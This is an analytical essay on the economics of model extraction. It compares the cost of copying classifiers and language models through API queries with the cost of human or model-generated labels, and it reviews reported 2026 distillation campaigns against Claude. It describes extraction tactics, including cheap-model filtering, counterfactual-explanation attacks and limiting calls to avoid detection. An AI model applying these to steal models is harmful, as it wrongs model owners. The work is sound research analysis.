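The advantage appeared when the researchers asked two questions, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. It disappeared when they asked a single overall question. They had introduced the two questions because people hardly agreed with one another in a pilot that used only one. Such pilots take time and money, but Hakimi and colleagues leave them out of the costs for both people and models because the same instructions served both.

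*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) reports a much worse result from general models. The task was to sort reports of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack, and one incident could belong to several types. An answer counted as correct only if all nine yes-or-no decisions were right.

| Model | Trained on labelled incidents? | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Yes | 79.7 |
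| Confli-mBERT | Yes | 75.8 |
| ConflLlama | Yes | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 65.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 56.5 |

ConfliBERT is tiny by current standards, with 110 million parameters, but it beat every API that Meher tested. However, these were cheaper commercial models, and they received only the names of the nine types, with no examples and no room for reasoning. A stronger model with a full set of coding rules would probably do better.

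Meher puts the one-time cost of fine-tuning at $5 to $15 and the cost of a single pass through an API at $33 to $150. But the fine-tuned models needed labels. Confli-mBERT was trained on 170,623 incidents that the database's staff had already classified, and those labels would have cost over $7,000 even at 4.3 cents each. A small model is a good substitute for an API once somebody has paid for its training set, and running it then costs little. On one benchmark, Valdes Gonzalez estimated that a million requests would cost $7 to $11 with small fine-tuned models, compared with $463 to $2,702 for prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

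### The price of random errors

Suppose that a task has two classes and each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the input and of the other labels. Write the classes as +1 and −1. A label that should be +1 is +1 with probability $1-e$ and −1 with probability $e$, so its average value is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

With 10% errors, the average falls from 1 to 0.8, and each label carries a signal only 0.8 times as strong. The random scatter in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To offset the weaker signal, $\sqrt{n}$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, so the number of examples grows by

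$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

| Error rate | Examples needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 2.78 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |

At 50% the labels are random, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The formula is a rule of thumb that assumes the scatter of each label stays about the same and ignores how a particular network reacts to noise.

Each extra example also needs an input, so errors multiply the whole cost of an example, from $a + l$ to

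$$\frac{a + l}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

Saving on labels makes the least sense where inputs are expensive, because label errors force the builder to find more inputs. If gpt-5.4-nano made 10% random errors, the builder would need 56% more examples. With free inputs, that would raise the effective price of a label from 0.024 to 0.038 cents, still about a hundredth of the price of one Prolific judgement. With scans at $2 each, it would add about $1.13 to the cost of every example, so a perfect human label would be worth up to $1.13.

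The same reasoning shows when to pay several annotators per item. If three people each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$, or 2.8%. That reduces the multiplier from 1.56 to 1.12 but triples the price of labelling each item. Three labels per item are worth buying only if $1.12(a + 3l) < 1.56(a + l)$, which requires an input to cost more than about four times as much as a label. If the inputs are free photographs, it's better to label more of them once each. In practice, people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so a majority vote helps less than this calculation suggests.

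Test labels need more care than training labels because errors in them distort the measured accuracy of the finished model. Hakimi and colleagues therefore used one label for each training comment and three or six for each test comment. Even so, an expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments disagreed with the majority label on 11.7% of them. Human labels, like model labels and the victim's answers, therefore need a correction for errors.

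### Systematic errors

The formula doesn't apply when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of comments criticise border policy without being hostile to immigrants, and a model labels all of these as hostile and everything else correctly. The overall error rate is 10%, as before, but a classifier trained on these labels will learn to flag criticism of border policy as hostile. Because $e$ is 1 within that group, every new label from it reinforces the wrong rule, and accuracy will stay near 90% however many examples the builder adds.

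Real model labels have errors of this kind. Hakimi and colleagues had two models label the same 25,974 comments, each in two ways. GPT-5.2 marked 5,651 comments as hostile when it answered two separate questions and 7,847 when it answered a single one, so at least 2,196 labels changed only because the task was worded differently. Qwen3.5, an openly available model, marked 7,961 with reasoning switched on and 8,315 without. Only GPT-5.2 with two questions produced classifiers with about the same balance of false alarms and misses as classifiers trained on human labels. The other three versions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition.

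Over-flagging seems to be common. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites Pangakis and Wolken (2025), who found that language models tend to catch most of the relevant items but also mark many irrelevant ones. In their study, having people repeatedly refine the prompt only partly corrected this. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can shift the labels.

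A builder can't find such patterns from model labels alone. If the same model labels the test set, its mistakes appear there too, and a classifier that has copied them gets a high score, so someone has to label a sample independently. Hilbig advises starting with 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases from the actual task and trying several models on them. If the true error rate is 10%, a random sample of 300 estimates it to within about 3.4 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 5.9.

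Such a sample would reveal an error that affects a tenth of all comments, since it would contain about 30 affected comments. It is much weaker on rare classes. The three rarest types of attack make up 1.7% of Meher's test data, so 300 random incidents would include about five of them in total. A builder who cares about rare classes needs to find extra examples and have them labelled.

People checking labels should not see the model's answer first. *Double Triangle Annotation* summarises research in which annotators who saw a model's label became more confident but no faster, and tended to defer to the label.

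At 4.3 cents per judgement, having three people check each of 300 comments costs about $39, more than three times the $12 it would cost to label 50,000 with gpt-5.4-nano. For scans at the assumed $5 per reading, the same check costs $4,500. When a model supplies the labels, the human check can easily be the largest part of the labelling bill, and falling model prices can't bring the total below the cost of that check.

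### Falling prices

Model prices are falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 per question with another OpenAI model.

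The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Language models have been able to do many simple labelling tasks for years, so those tasks may already be in the slower phase. At 13-fold per year, gpt-5.5's 0.43-cent labels would cost 0.03 cents a year later, and at 4.7-fold they would cost 0.09 cents. None of the five benchmarks measures annotation, so both figures are rough guesses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates of the trend, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

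The same trend lowers the fees of victim models that are language models. Suppose a builder needs 50,000 labels and can get them from the victim for 0.2 cents each or from another model for 0.4 cents. Copying saves $100 before accounting for the risk of detection. If both prices fall 13-fold, the victim's labels still cost half as much, but the saving is less than $8. The expected loss from detection doesn't fall with the price of computing, so the same risk offsets a larger share of the saving every year.

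Owners of specialised models have less reason to follow the downward trend in prices, because a small classifier was already cheap to run and its fee mostly reflects what customers will pay. Human wages don't follow the trend. The comparison with human labels therefore becomes less relevant each year, but only for tasks that a general model can do.

### Where models can't supply the label

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* points to earlier findings that language models do worse at labelling when it requires specialised knowledge or moral judgement, for example in detecting sarcasm. *Double Triangle Annotation* notes that quality can drop for languages other than English. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* found models competitive even on historical varieties of English, but warns that they may have trouble dividing words into their parts because they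 process text in chunks that don't match those parts.

The prices and scores above all come from text. They don't show what an adequate label costs for an X-ray or a photograph of a faulty weld, and a high score on political texts is no evidence about either. A builder who wants to use model labels for specialist images has to measure the error rate on images that specialists have already graded. If that rate is 30%, the builder needs more than six times as many images, assuming the errors are random. Errors on scans of a rare disease may well not be.

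Confidentiality can rule out a source of labels even if the labels are good. Customers who sent material to Mechanical Turk for review had to specify that it contained no personal information, according to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*. Hilbig notes that rules on the use of data can prohibit sending it to an outside API. A model on the builder's own computer avoids both problems but loses some quality on complex tasks. Some providers' terms also restrict training on their models' outputs.

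For other tasks, the label isn't in the input. A lender's model may have learned from records of who repaid their loans. An annotator or a language model can guess from an application whether the applicant will repay, but the outcome didn't exist when the applicant filled in the form. To get true labels without the lender's records, a newcomer would have to make loans and wait. Lending $1,000 to each of 10,000 people ties up $10 million. If 5% never pay anything back, the labels cost $500,000 in lost principal, or $50 each, before subtracting the interest the others pay.

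The owner's decisions can be just as hard to obtain. An insurer may have trained a model on which claims its investigators chose to pursue, or a shop on which of its internal categories each product went into. Outsiders can see the claim or the product but not the rule. Meher's comparison is a mild example, because the line between an assassination and an armed assault depends partly on the database's conventions. The general models had the category names, while the fine-tuned ones were trained on 170,623 earlier decisions, which probably explains some of the 14-point gap between the best model of each kind. The terrorism database is available to researchers, so a builder could learn its conventions from the records themselves. When the records are private, the victim's answers may be the only affordable source of information about them, although the answers are predictions and some will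 be wrong.

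## When copying a classifier is cheaper than labelling data

Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same in-distribution inputs with three kinds of label: the probabilities that the victim model returned, the class that it ranked highest, and the true label from the dataset. The copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. In this setting, an attacker would have little reason to pay more for the victim's answers than for labels from elsewhere.

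For an attacker with suitable inputs, the victim model therefore served only as a labelling oracle, used in place of an annotator. Its owner may have spent years on the architecture and training, but the copy seems to benefit from little of that work except through correct labels. If so, each answer from the API is worth what a correct label would cost elsewhere.

Soft labels did help attackers who had only 500 real images and sent random noise for the rest of their queries. Human annotators can't label random noise, so these attackers had to get those labels from the victim model. But even with soft labels, the copy was wrong more than half the time.

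### Soft labels on unfamiliar inputs

Other researchers have found larger differences. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, note that soft labels produced better copies than hard labels in every earlier paper that compared them. In one attack they list, which used 100,000 unrelated photographs, the copy was 88.2% accurate with soft labels and 53.6% with hard ones.

Poor inputs explain much of this, but the design of Shafran and colleagues' experiment probably matters too. Their attacker's inputs were a random part of the victim's training data. A network usually classifies its training images correctly and with almost complete certainty, so the three kinds of label may have been nearly identical.

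The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* support this explanation. The attacker queried three CIFAR-10 classifiers of different quality and received only class names in return. In the runs below, the attacker sent 45,000 images, either from the victims' own training set or from CINIC-10, another collection with the same ten classes. The copy was always a ResNet-18, a standard image network, that started from ImageNet weights.

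| Victim | Victim's accuracy (%) | Copy, victims' training images (%) | Copy, CINIC-10 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76 | 95.28 | 87.59 |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.61 | 95.29 | 89.43 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14 | 95.39 | 91.44 |

When the victims labelled their own training images, the choice of victim made almost no difference to the copy. The copy even beat SimpleNet by 3.5 points, probably because it used pretrained weights, which any builder could also download. When the images came from CINIC-10, better victims produced better copies, presumably because they made fewer mistakes on images they hadn't been trained on.

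This makes copying with hard labels look slightly worse than it did in the original experiment, since a careful annotator would avoid some of those mistakes. The question is still open for soft labels, because on new inputs the probabilities may contain information that they didn't contain in Shafran and colleagues' test. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with generated pictures, for example, soft labels added about seven points of accuracy.

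The break-even formula can allow for this. Suppose that one soft label trains the copy as well as $k$ labels from another source. A builder then needs $kD$ inputs to match an attacker who has $D$ and sends each once. The two routes cost the same when

$$D(a + f) + R = kD(a + l),$$

which gives

$$f^* = kl + (k-1)a - \frac{R}{D}.$$

If $k = 1$, the break-even fee is again the price of a label minus an allowance for detection. If $k = 2$ and an input costs 10 cents, the fee stays above 10 cents before subtracting that allowance, however cheap labels become, because each soft label saves the attacker from finding another input. If inputs are free, the extra information in a soft label is worth only as much as the extra cheap labels that would replace it. Some builders can also get soft labels without querying the victim's model, by running another capable model on their own computers and using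 its probabilities.

### What a falling label price changes

Suppose an attacker and a builder use the same 50,000 inputs, and the attacker's expected loss from detection is $500, or 1 cent per input. If human labels cost 4.3 cents each, the break-even fee is 3.3 cents per call. If labels cost less than 1 cent, the break-even fee is negative, which means copying costs more than labelling even when API calls are free. At 0.024 cents, the price of a label from gpt-5.4-nano, the difference is almost a cent per input.

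Cheaper labels also make a model less valuable to anyone who might copy it, since nobody needs to pay more for a copy than it costs to build an equally good model. If the inputs are free and training costs $100, replacing the model costs $2,250 with human labels and $112 with labels from gpt-5.4-nano. If each input costs 10 cents, the figures are $7,250 and $5,112. Cheap labels therefore remove most of the protection that labelling costs used to provide, unless the inputs are also expensive to collect.

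The main alternative to copying a classifier is then to label data with a general language model and train a new classifier on those labels. This is also distillation, but of the language model rather than the existing classifier. The classifier's owner may still lose business, because a heavy user who would once have copied it to avoid its fees can now build a replacement cheaply without querying it.

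An attacker can also use a cheap language model to write customer reviews or support messages instead of collecting them. At the illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, a 100-token review costs 0.15 cents. But an attacker who asks for a positive or negative review already has its label. The same was true of the generated pictures in *Attackers Can Do Better*. The three victim models classified between 88% and 97% of them as what they were meant to show, so most of the answers only confirmed what the attacker already knew.

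An attacker can also use a cheap model to filter the victim's answers, keeping only those on which the two models agree. Suppose a task has two classes, and the victim is wrong on about 10% of inputs and the cheap model on about 15%, independently. Both are right on 76.5% of inputs and both wrong on 1.5%, so they agree on 78%, and the error rate among the answers kept is 1.9%. By the rule for random errors, the attacker then needs about 1.39 inputs, including the discarded ones, to replace each perfect label, instead of 1.56 without the filter, which saves 11% of the inputs and calls. The real benefit is probably smaller, because models tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and discarding disagreements removes many of the examples near a boundary.

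Querying the victim only when the cheap model is unsure would save more. If that happens for 10% of the 50,000 inputs, the attacker makes 5,000 calls and is less likely to attract attention. But a builder can have human annotators label the same 5,000 inputs for $215. Without the cheap model, human labelling would cost $2,150, so the most an attacker can save by querying the victim instead of paying annotators falls by nine-tenths.

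### Three estimates

The estimates below cover a sentiment classifier, a medical classifier and a model of loan repayment. They exclude training and the labelled test set, which should cost about the same whether you copy a classifier or label the data yourself. An asterisk marks an assumed figure.

| | Sentiment | Medical | Loan repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled examples needed | 50,000* | 20,000* | 10,000* |
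| Cost of an input to the attacker | $0* | $2* | $0* |
| Victim's fee per call | $0.001 | $0.50* | $1* |
| Number of calls | 50,000* | 31,250* | 20,000* |
| Expected loss from detection | $500* | $20,000* | $50,000* |
| **Cost of copying** | **$550** | **$98,125** | **$70,000** |
| Price of a human label | $0.043 | $5* | $50* |
| Price of a model label | $0.00024 | $0.01* | none available |

The estimated losses from detection are based on a 5% chance of losing $10,000 for the sentiment classifier, and a 10% chance of losing $200,000 and $500,000, respectively, for the other two.

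**A sentiment classifier.** The query fee is Krishna and colleagues' rough estimate for this kind of task. Having one crowd worker label each text would cost $2,150, so copying saves $1,600. Copying would remain cheaper until the fee reached 3.3 cents, 33 times the estimate. Labelling the texts with gpt-5.4-nano instead would cost $12. Copying is then more expensive even with no risk of detection, because the query fees alone are $50. Allowing for 10% random errors in the gpt-5.4-nano labels would raise the $12 only to about $19, since the texts are free.

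If the task needs labels from gpt-5.5, they cost $216, and copying saves $166 before counting the risk of detection. Copying becomes the worse choice if the expected loss from detection is more than $166. Whether copying is cheaper therefore depends on the price of an adequate label, and the risk of detection matters only if that price is above the API fee. Similarly, for a classifier of everyday photographs with API fees of $1 to $2 per thousand calls, copying is cheaper than buying hand labels at 4 cents each, but not cheaper than using adequate model labels at less than 0.1 cents each.

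Medical scans cost money whether the attacker copies a classifier or pays specialists to label the data, so this estimate has to include the extra scans needed to make up for label errors. Suppose the model only has to detect whether a disease is present, 20,000 perfectly labelled scans are enough, and specialists make no mistakes. If the victim model makes random errors on 10% of unfamiliar scans, the attacker needs 1.56 times as many scans to copy it, or 31,250. These cost $62,500 to obtain and $15,625 to send, and the risk of detection adds $20,000.

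Specialists would charge $100,000 to label 20,000 scans, which cost another $40,000 to obtain. Copying saves about $42,000, and the break-even fee is $1.84. If a general model can read the scans for 1 cent each, the result depends on how often it is wrong:

| General model's error rate | Scans needed | Cost of scans and labels | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31,250 | $62,813 | below zero |
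| 18% | 48,828 | $98,145 | $0.50 |
| 20% | 55,556 | $111,667 | $0.93 |

Copying stops being worthwhile when the general model's error rate falls below about 18%. Above about 23%, the builder would do better to hire specialists than to use the general model, so the break-even fee stays at $1.84. The price of a model label hardly matters, since raising it from 1 cent to 10 cents would add only $2,813 at an error rate of 10%. To judge how exposed a medical model is to copying, a provider should therefore test how well current general models read the same scans, including scans showing rare forms of the disease.

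**A model trained on private outcomes.** Suppose a lender sells a repayment score through an API. An attacker could collect labels by making the 10,000 loans of $1,000 from the earlier example, which would cost $500,000 in lost principal, or $50 per label. Alternatively, the attacker could make up 20,000 applications at no cost and send them to the API for $20,000. Including the risk of detection, copying costs $70,000. The break-even fee, at which copying would cost as much as making the loans, is $22.50 per query.

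It would cost about $43 to have a language model like gpt-5.5 guess whether each of 10,000 applicants will repay. Putting that figure into the formula gives a break-even fee of about −$2.50, but the result is meaningless because the labels must record whether applicants actually repaid. If 95% of borrowers repay, a labeller who predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time but can't identify the borrowers who won't repay. A fall in the price of ordinary labels therefore doesn't affect the estimate based on actual repayments.

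At 10% interest, the 9,500 borrowers who repay their loans bring in $950,000. If raising $10 million for a year costs $500,000, the newcomer loses only $50,000 overall and pays $5 per outcome instead of $50. That equals the attacker's expected loss from detection, so the break-even query fee is zero. The newcomer would also have real outcomes rather than another lender's predictions. But many attackers don't have the year or the $10 million that lending requires.

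Copying can take far fewer than 20,000 calls if the lender's model is simple. A logistic regression with 100 inputs takes 101 calls if the API returns exact probabilities. At $50 per outcome and the same risk of detection, the attacker could pay more than $4,000 per call and copying would still be cheaper than labelling data.

Services that explain their decisions may reveal the model even faster. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as $4,000 more income, so it identifies a point at or just past the boundary between approval and refusal. If the boundary is a straight line or a plane and the explanation gives the nearest point on it, the line from the application to that point is perpendicular to the boundary, so one explanation reveals the whole rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026),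 a survey, describes algorithms that use such explanations to reconstruct decision trees and combinations of trees, as well as similar attacks on linear classifiers.

### Disagreement about the threat

Shafran and colleagues conclude that current evaluations misinterpret how well extraction works because they overlook how much the attacker's own data contributes. Zhao and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and call extraction a systemic threat to machine learning services, citing research on copying language models, driving systems and financial risk models. Those examples are good evidence that people can copy models, but they don't show that copying is worthwhile. Extraction threatens a provider with cheap imitation only if the attacker couldn't get equally good labels for less, and for many text tasks attackers now can.

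*Attackers Can Do Better* argues that earlier research underestimated the danger. Using generated pictures and active learning, its copies reached 75% to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 calls that returned only hard labels. Earlier data-free attacks typically used millions of calls. But Shi and colleagues trained a model on generated pictures without any calls, and it was 80.6% accurate, so the result doesn't show that the 10,000 calls were worth making.

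With 1,000 of the victim's own training images, the attack reached 84.5%. Having people label 1,000 images would cost about $43, so the attacker could have saved at most that much on labels. Methods that need fewer API calls generally also let a builder use fewer labels, so the possible saving shrinks along with the query fees.

Speed might justify paying more for the victim's labels than for labels from elsewhere. It is a good reason to copy the lender's model, because the alternative takes a year, but not to copy a sentiment classifier. At the pace of the crowd workers that Hakimi and colleagues hired, 50,000 judgements would take about 135 hours, but the commercial models in Hilbig's test took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per item, so they could label 50,000 items within a day, even one at a time.

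The economic argument is weakest when the attacker wants a copy for reconnaissance, which *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* points out can include preparing to reconstruct the victim's training data. Such an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the victim's model, so the price of labels from other sources doesn't limit what they would pay.

Training a copy on the victim's answers is a poor way to reproduce the victim's mistakes, however. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, copies with the victim's architecture, trained on 45,000 of the victim's own training images, reproduced 95% to 98% of its correct test-set answers but only 21% to 51% of its wrong ones. When the researchers altered images slightly to fool a copy, at most 16% of the images also fooled the victim, although the researchers suspect that larger alterations would have worked better. An attacker who wants to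 use the copy to prepare other attacks may therefore need more API calls than one who only wants an accurate copy.

Both sides rely on a narrow range of experiments. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 45 used CIFAR-10 or one of two simpler collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Almost anyone can label such pictures, so the victim model is especially easy to replace on these tasks. Results don't always carry over even among these collections. For example, one attack using random noise worked on digits but not on CIFAR-10. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2024) studies medical imaging models, for which labels are harder to replace.

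A graph neural network classifies items using both their features and the links between them, such as which products customers buy together. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on three graphs that were larger or less regular than those in its main comparison. Attacks without real data typically came within five percentage points of the strongest attacks that used it. On such graphs, an attacker might save on inputs more easily than Shafran and colleagues' results for images suggest.

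Some victim models return outputs that can't be bought from annotators. A graph foundation model, for example, is a large network that developers train once and reuse on new graphs. It returns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe each item. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the victim took 56 hours to train on graphics cards, while copies trained on its embeddings took about five minutes or less and remained accurate. Cheap labels don't help here, because the alternative to copying is to train a comparable model. But if a graphics card costs $2 an hour, the attacker saved only about $112 in computing, not counting any saving on data. For a victim that took a thousand times as much computing, the saving would be about $112,000, provided that small copies could still match it.

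## The bill for copying a large language model's abilities

A cheap language model can often supply a class label for a fraction of a cent, which removes much of the reason to copy a text classifier. But an attacker who wants to copy a leading language model's ability to prove theorems or repair software needs a complete response as the label for each input. This could be a worked proof or the record of a long session of running tests and editing files, preferably with the reasoning trace. Such a response costs more to buy than a class name, and commissioning one from a person costs far more still.

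At $15 per million output tokens, a 10,000-token response costs 15 cents. That is roughly 7,500 words, more than most experts could write in a day, so an expert would have to write a shorter one. If an expert charges $100 an hour and writes a compact solution in one hour, that solution costs as much as 667 responses from the model. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts. A million responses would cost $150,000 from the model and $100 million from experts.

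Some companies pay for expert writing on a large scale. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra points out that suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by having specialists solve tasks and write down their reasoning. He suspects that Chinese companies train on model outputs instead of buying this work because the outputs are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality. Zyphra also trains on model outputs.

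Almost any leading language model would be worth copying if the only alternative were paying experts to write the training data. An expected loss of $50 million from being caught, spread over a million responses, would only lower the break-even fee from $100 to $50 per response. But training data can come from other sources, and a model trained on a million good responses may not produce equally good ones.

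### From Alpaca to reasoning traces

Alpaca, a model that Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released in 2023, made copying a language model look very cheap. The team started with 175 tasks written by people, then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more tasks in the same style and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on these examples cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

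Alpaca's $600 cost doesn't include training LLaMA, the model it started from. That training took Meta about 82,000 hours of graphics-card time, which comes to over $120,000 at $1.50 an hour. Anyone who starts from LLaMA avoids that expense, so the $600 is the cost of changing how an existing model answers.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT to test how much ability this kind of copying transfers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. However, the copies reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and they closed little or none of the gap on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. Adding more ordinary conversations didn't help.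 Starting with a larger model did, as did using imitation data aimed at the skill being tested, such as ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions.

Style is still a bad way to judge a copy, but the finding that imitation transfers little ability is less general now that labels can include long reasoning traces. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were short and had no such traces, so a copy's training data contained the results of calculations but little of the search for them. A trace of several thousand tokens includes failed attempts, checks and corrections, and a copy can learn to go through similar steps before it answers.

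DeepSeek tested this by fine-tuning smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on responses from R1, the reasoning model it released openly in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. That is still 27 times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

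| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Copy, Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Copy, Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Copy, Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Copy, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest copy scores within ten points of its teacher on all three tests, while the smallest scores 51 points below it on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. It guesses that the saving is several-fold over a broad range of abilities, but describes the evidence as patchy. It also warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that small ones often do badly on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge,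 which fits the 2023 result.

### Prompts as the scarce input

Alpaca's prompts cost almost nothing because a model wrote them. Prompts that teach a model to complete long, difficult tasks are harder to get, and Lambert writes that finding them is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. The most useful ones come with an environment where the model can act and a program can check the outcome. For a software repair, the environment includes a codebase with a real fault, everything needed to run it, and tests that fail until someone fixes the fault.

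Suppose that such a task costs $20 to build and one response costs 15 cents. An attacker would then pay $2 million to build 100,000 tasks and $15,000 in query fees to get one response to each. A higher fee would hardly affect this attacker, who could also afford to request ten responses to every task and keep the best.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how several Chinese laboratories avoided the expense of writing prompts. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi took conversations between their own models and their customers, sent them to Anthropic's model Claude, and trained on Claude's responses. Xiaomi had offered one of its models in an extended free trial, possibly to attract developers whose sessions it could use. A free trial uses computing power, but the customers supply real problems from real codebases. The report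 also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, so it paid for prompts and labels together.

These prompts carry legal risk. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in the sessions, and thinks the practice probably broke privacy laws. Any resulting penalties belong in $R$, the expected loss from detection.

Some API calls prepare or check training data without producing a complete example. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to score and filter training data. Dividing a campaign's cost by its number of calls therefore doesn't give the price of a training example.

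Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argued in mid-2026 that Chinese start-ups distil because they are short of data, and that laboratories inside large companies such as Alibaba have less need to. That may be true of prompts, since large companies get plenty from their customers, but those prompts don't come with expert answers. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has measured.

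### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026. In June, it sent two US senators a letter, which Reuters obtained and Freifeld (2026) described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The figures in the September report were larger. An exchange is one request and its response, and all the counts are minimums.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Where Anthropic gave the figure |
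|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before February 23 | 13 million | February post |
| Moonshot | Before February 23 | 3.4 million | February post |
| DeepSeek | Before February 23 | 150,000 | February post |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | June letter |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | September report |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | September report |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | September report |
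| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | September report |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | September report |

The periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding 28.8 million to 151 million would count some exchanges twice. The periods also vary in length, so DeepSeek's two-week count is hard to compare with Moonshot's three-month count.

Outsiders can't check the evidence behind Anthropic's attributions, such as account metadata. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean responses it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. A single coding session can take dozens of exchanges.

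In February, Anthropic said that the three laboratories had concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the new model's responses more than its predecessor's.

### The bill at list prices

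Anthropic didn't publish token counts for the February campaigns. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026), which gives a total of about 150 to 400 billion tokens. Most of those were MiniMax's.

At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet, and $5 and $25 for the larger Claude Opus. If every token were output, the bill would be between $2.25 million and $10 million. That estimate is probably too high, because in agentic work the customer's software keeps resending the growing record of the session, so most of the tokens are input. The last two rows below assume that 80% of the tokens are input.

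| Assumption | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All output, Opus | $3.75 million | $10 million |
| All output, Sonnet | $2.25 million | $6 million |
| 80% input, Sonnet | $0.81 million | $2.16 million |
| 80% input, nine-tenths of it cached, Sonnet | $0.52 million | $1.38 million |

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and kept. Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal input price to read it again. The table excludes the small surcharge for storing it.

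The number of tokens per exchange is as uncertain as the price. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies' campaigns against several American companies involved billions of tokens and millions of exchanges. Taken literally, that would be thousands of tokens per exchange at most. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million February exchanges would cost no more than $400,000.

The bill is small compared with what experts would charge for the same number of responses. At $100 per solution, 16 million responses would cost $1.6 billion. No laboratory would order that many, but even 100,000 expert solutions would cost $10 million, as much as the highest estimate in the table. The bill is also small for the companies involved. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). The bill looks larger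 compared with training costs. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, which is within the range for the February campaigns.

Applying Lambert's assumption to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. At the Opus prices above, those tokens would cost $38 million to $94 million if they were all output, or $14 million to $34 million if 80% were uncached input.

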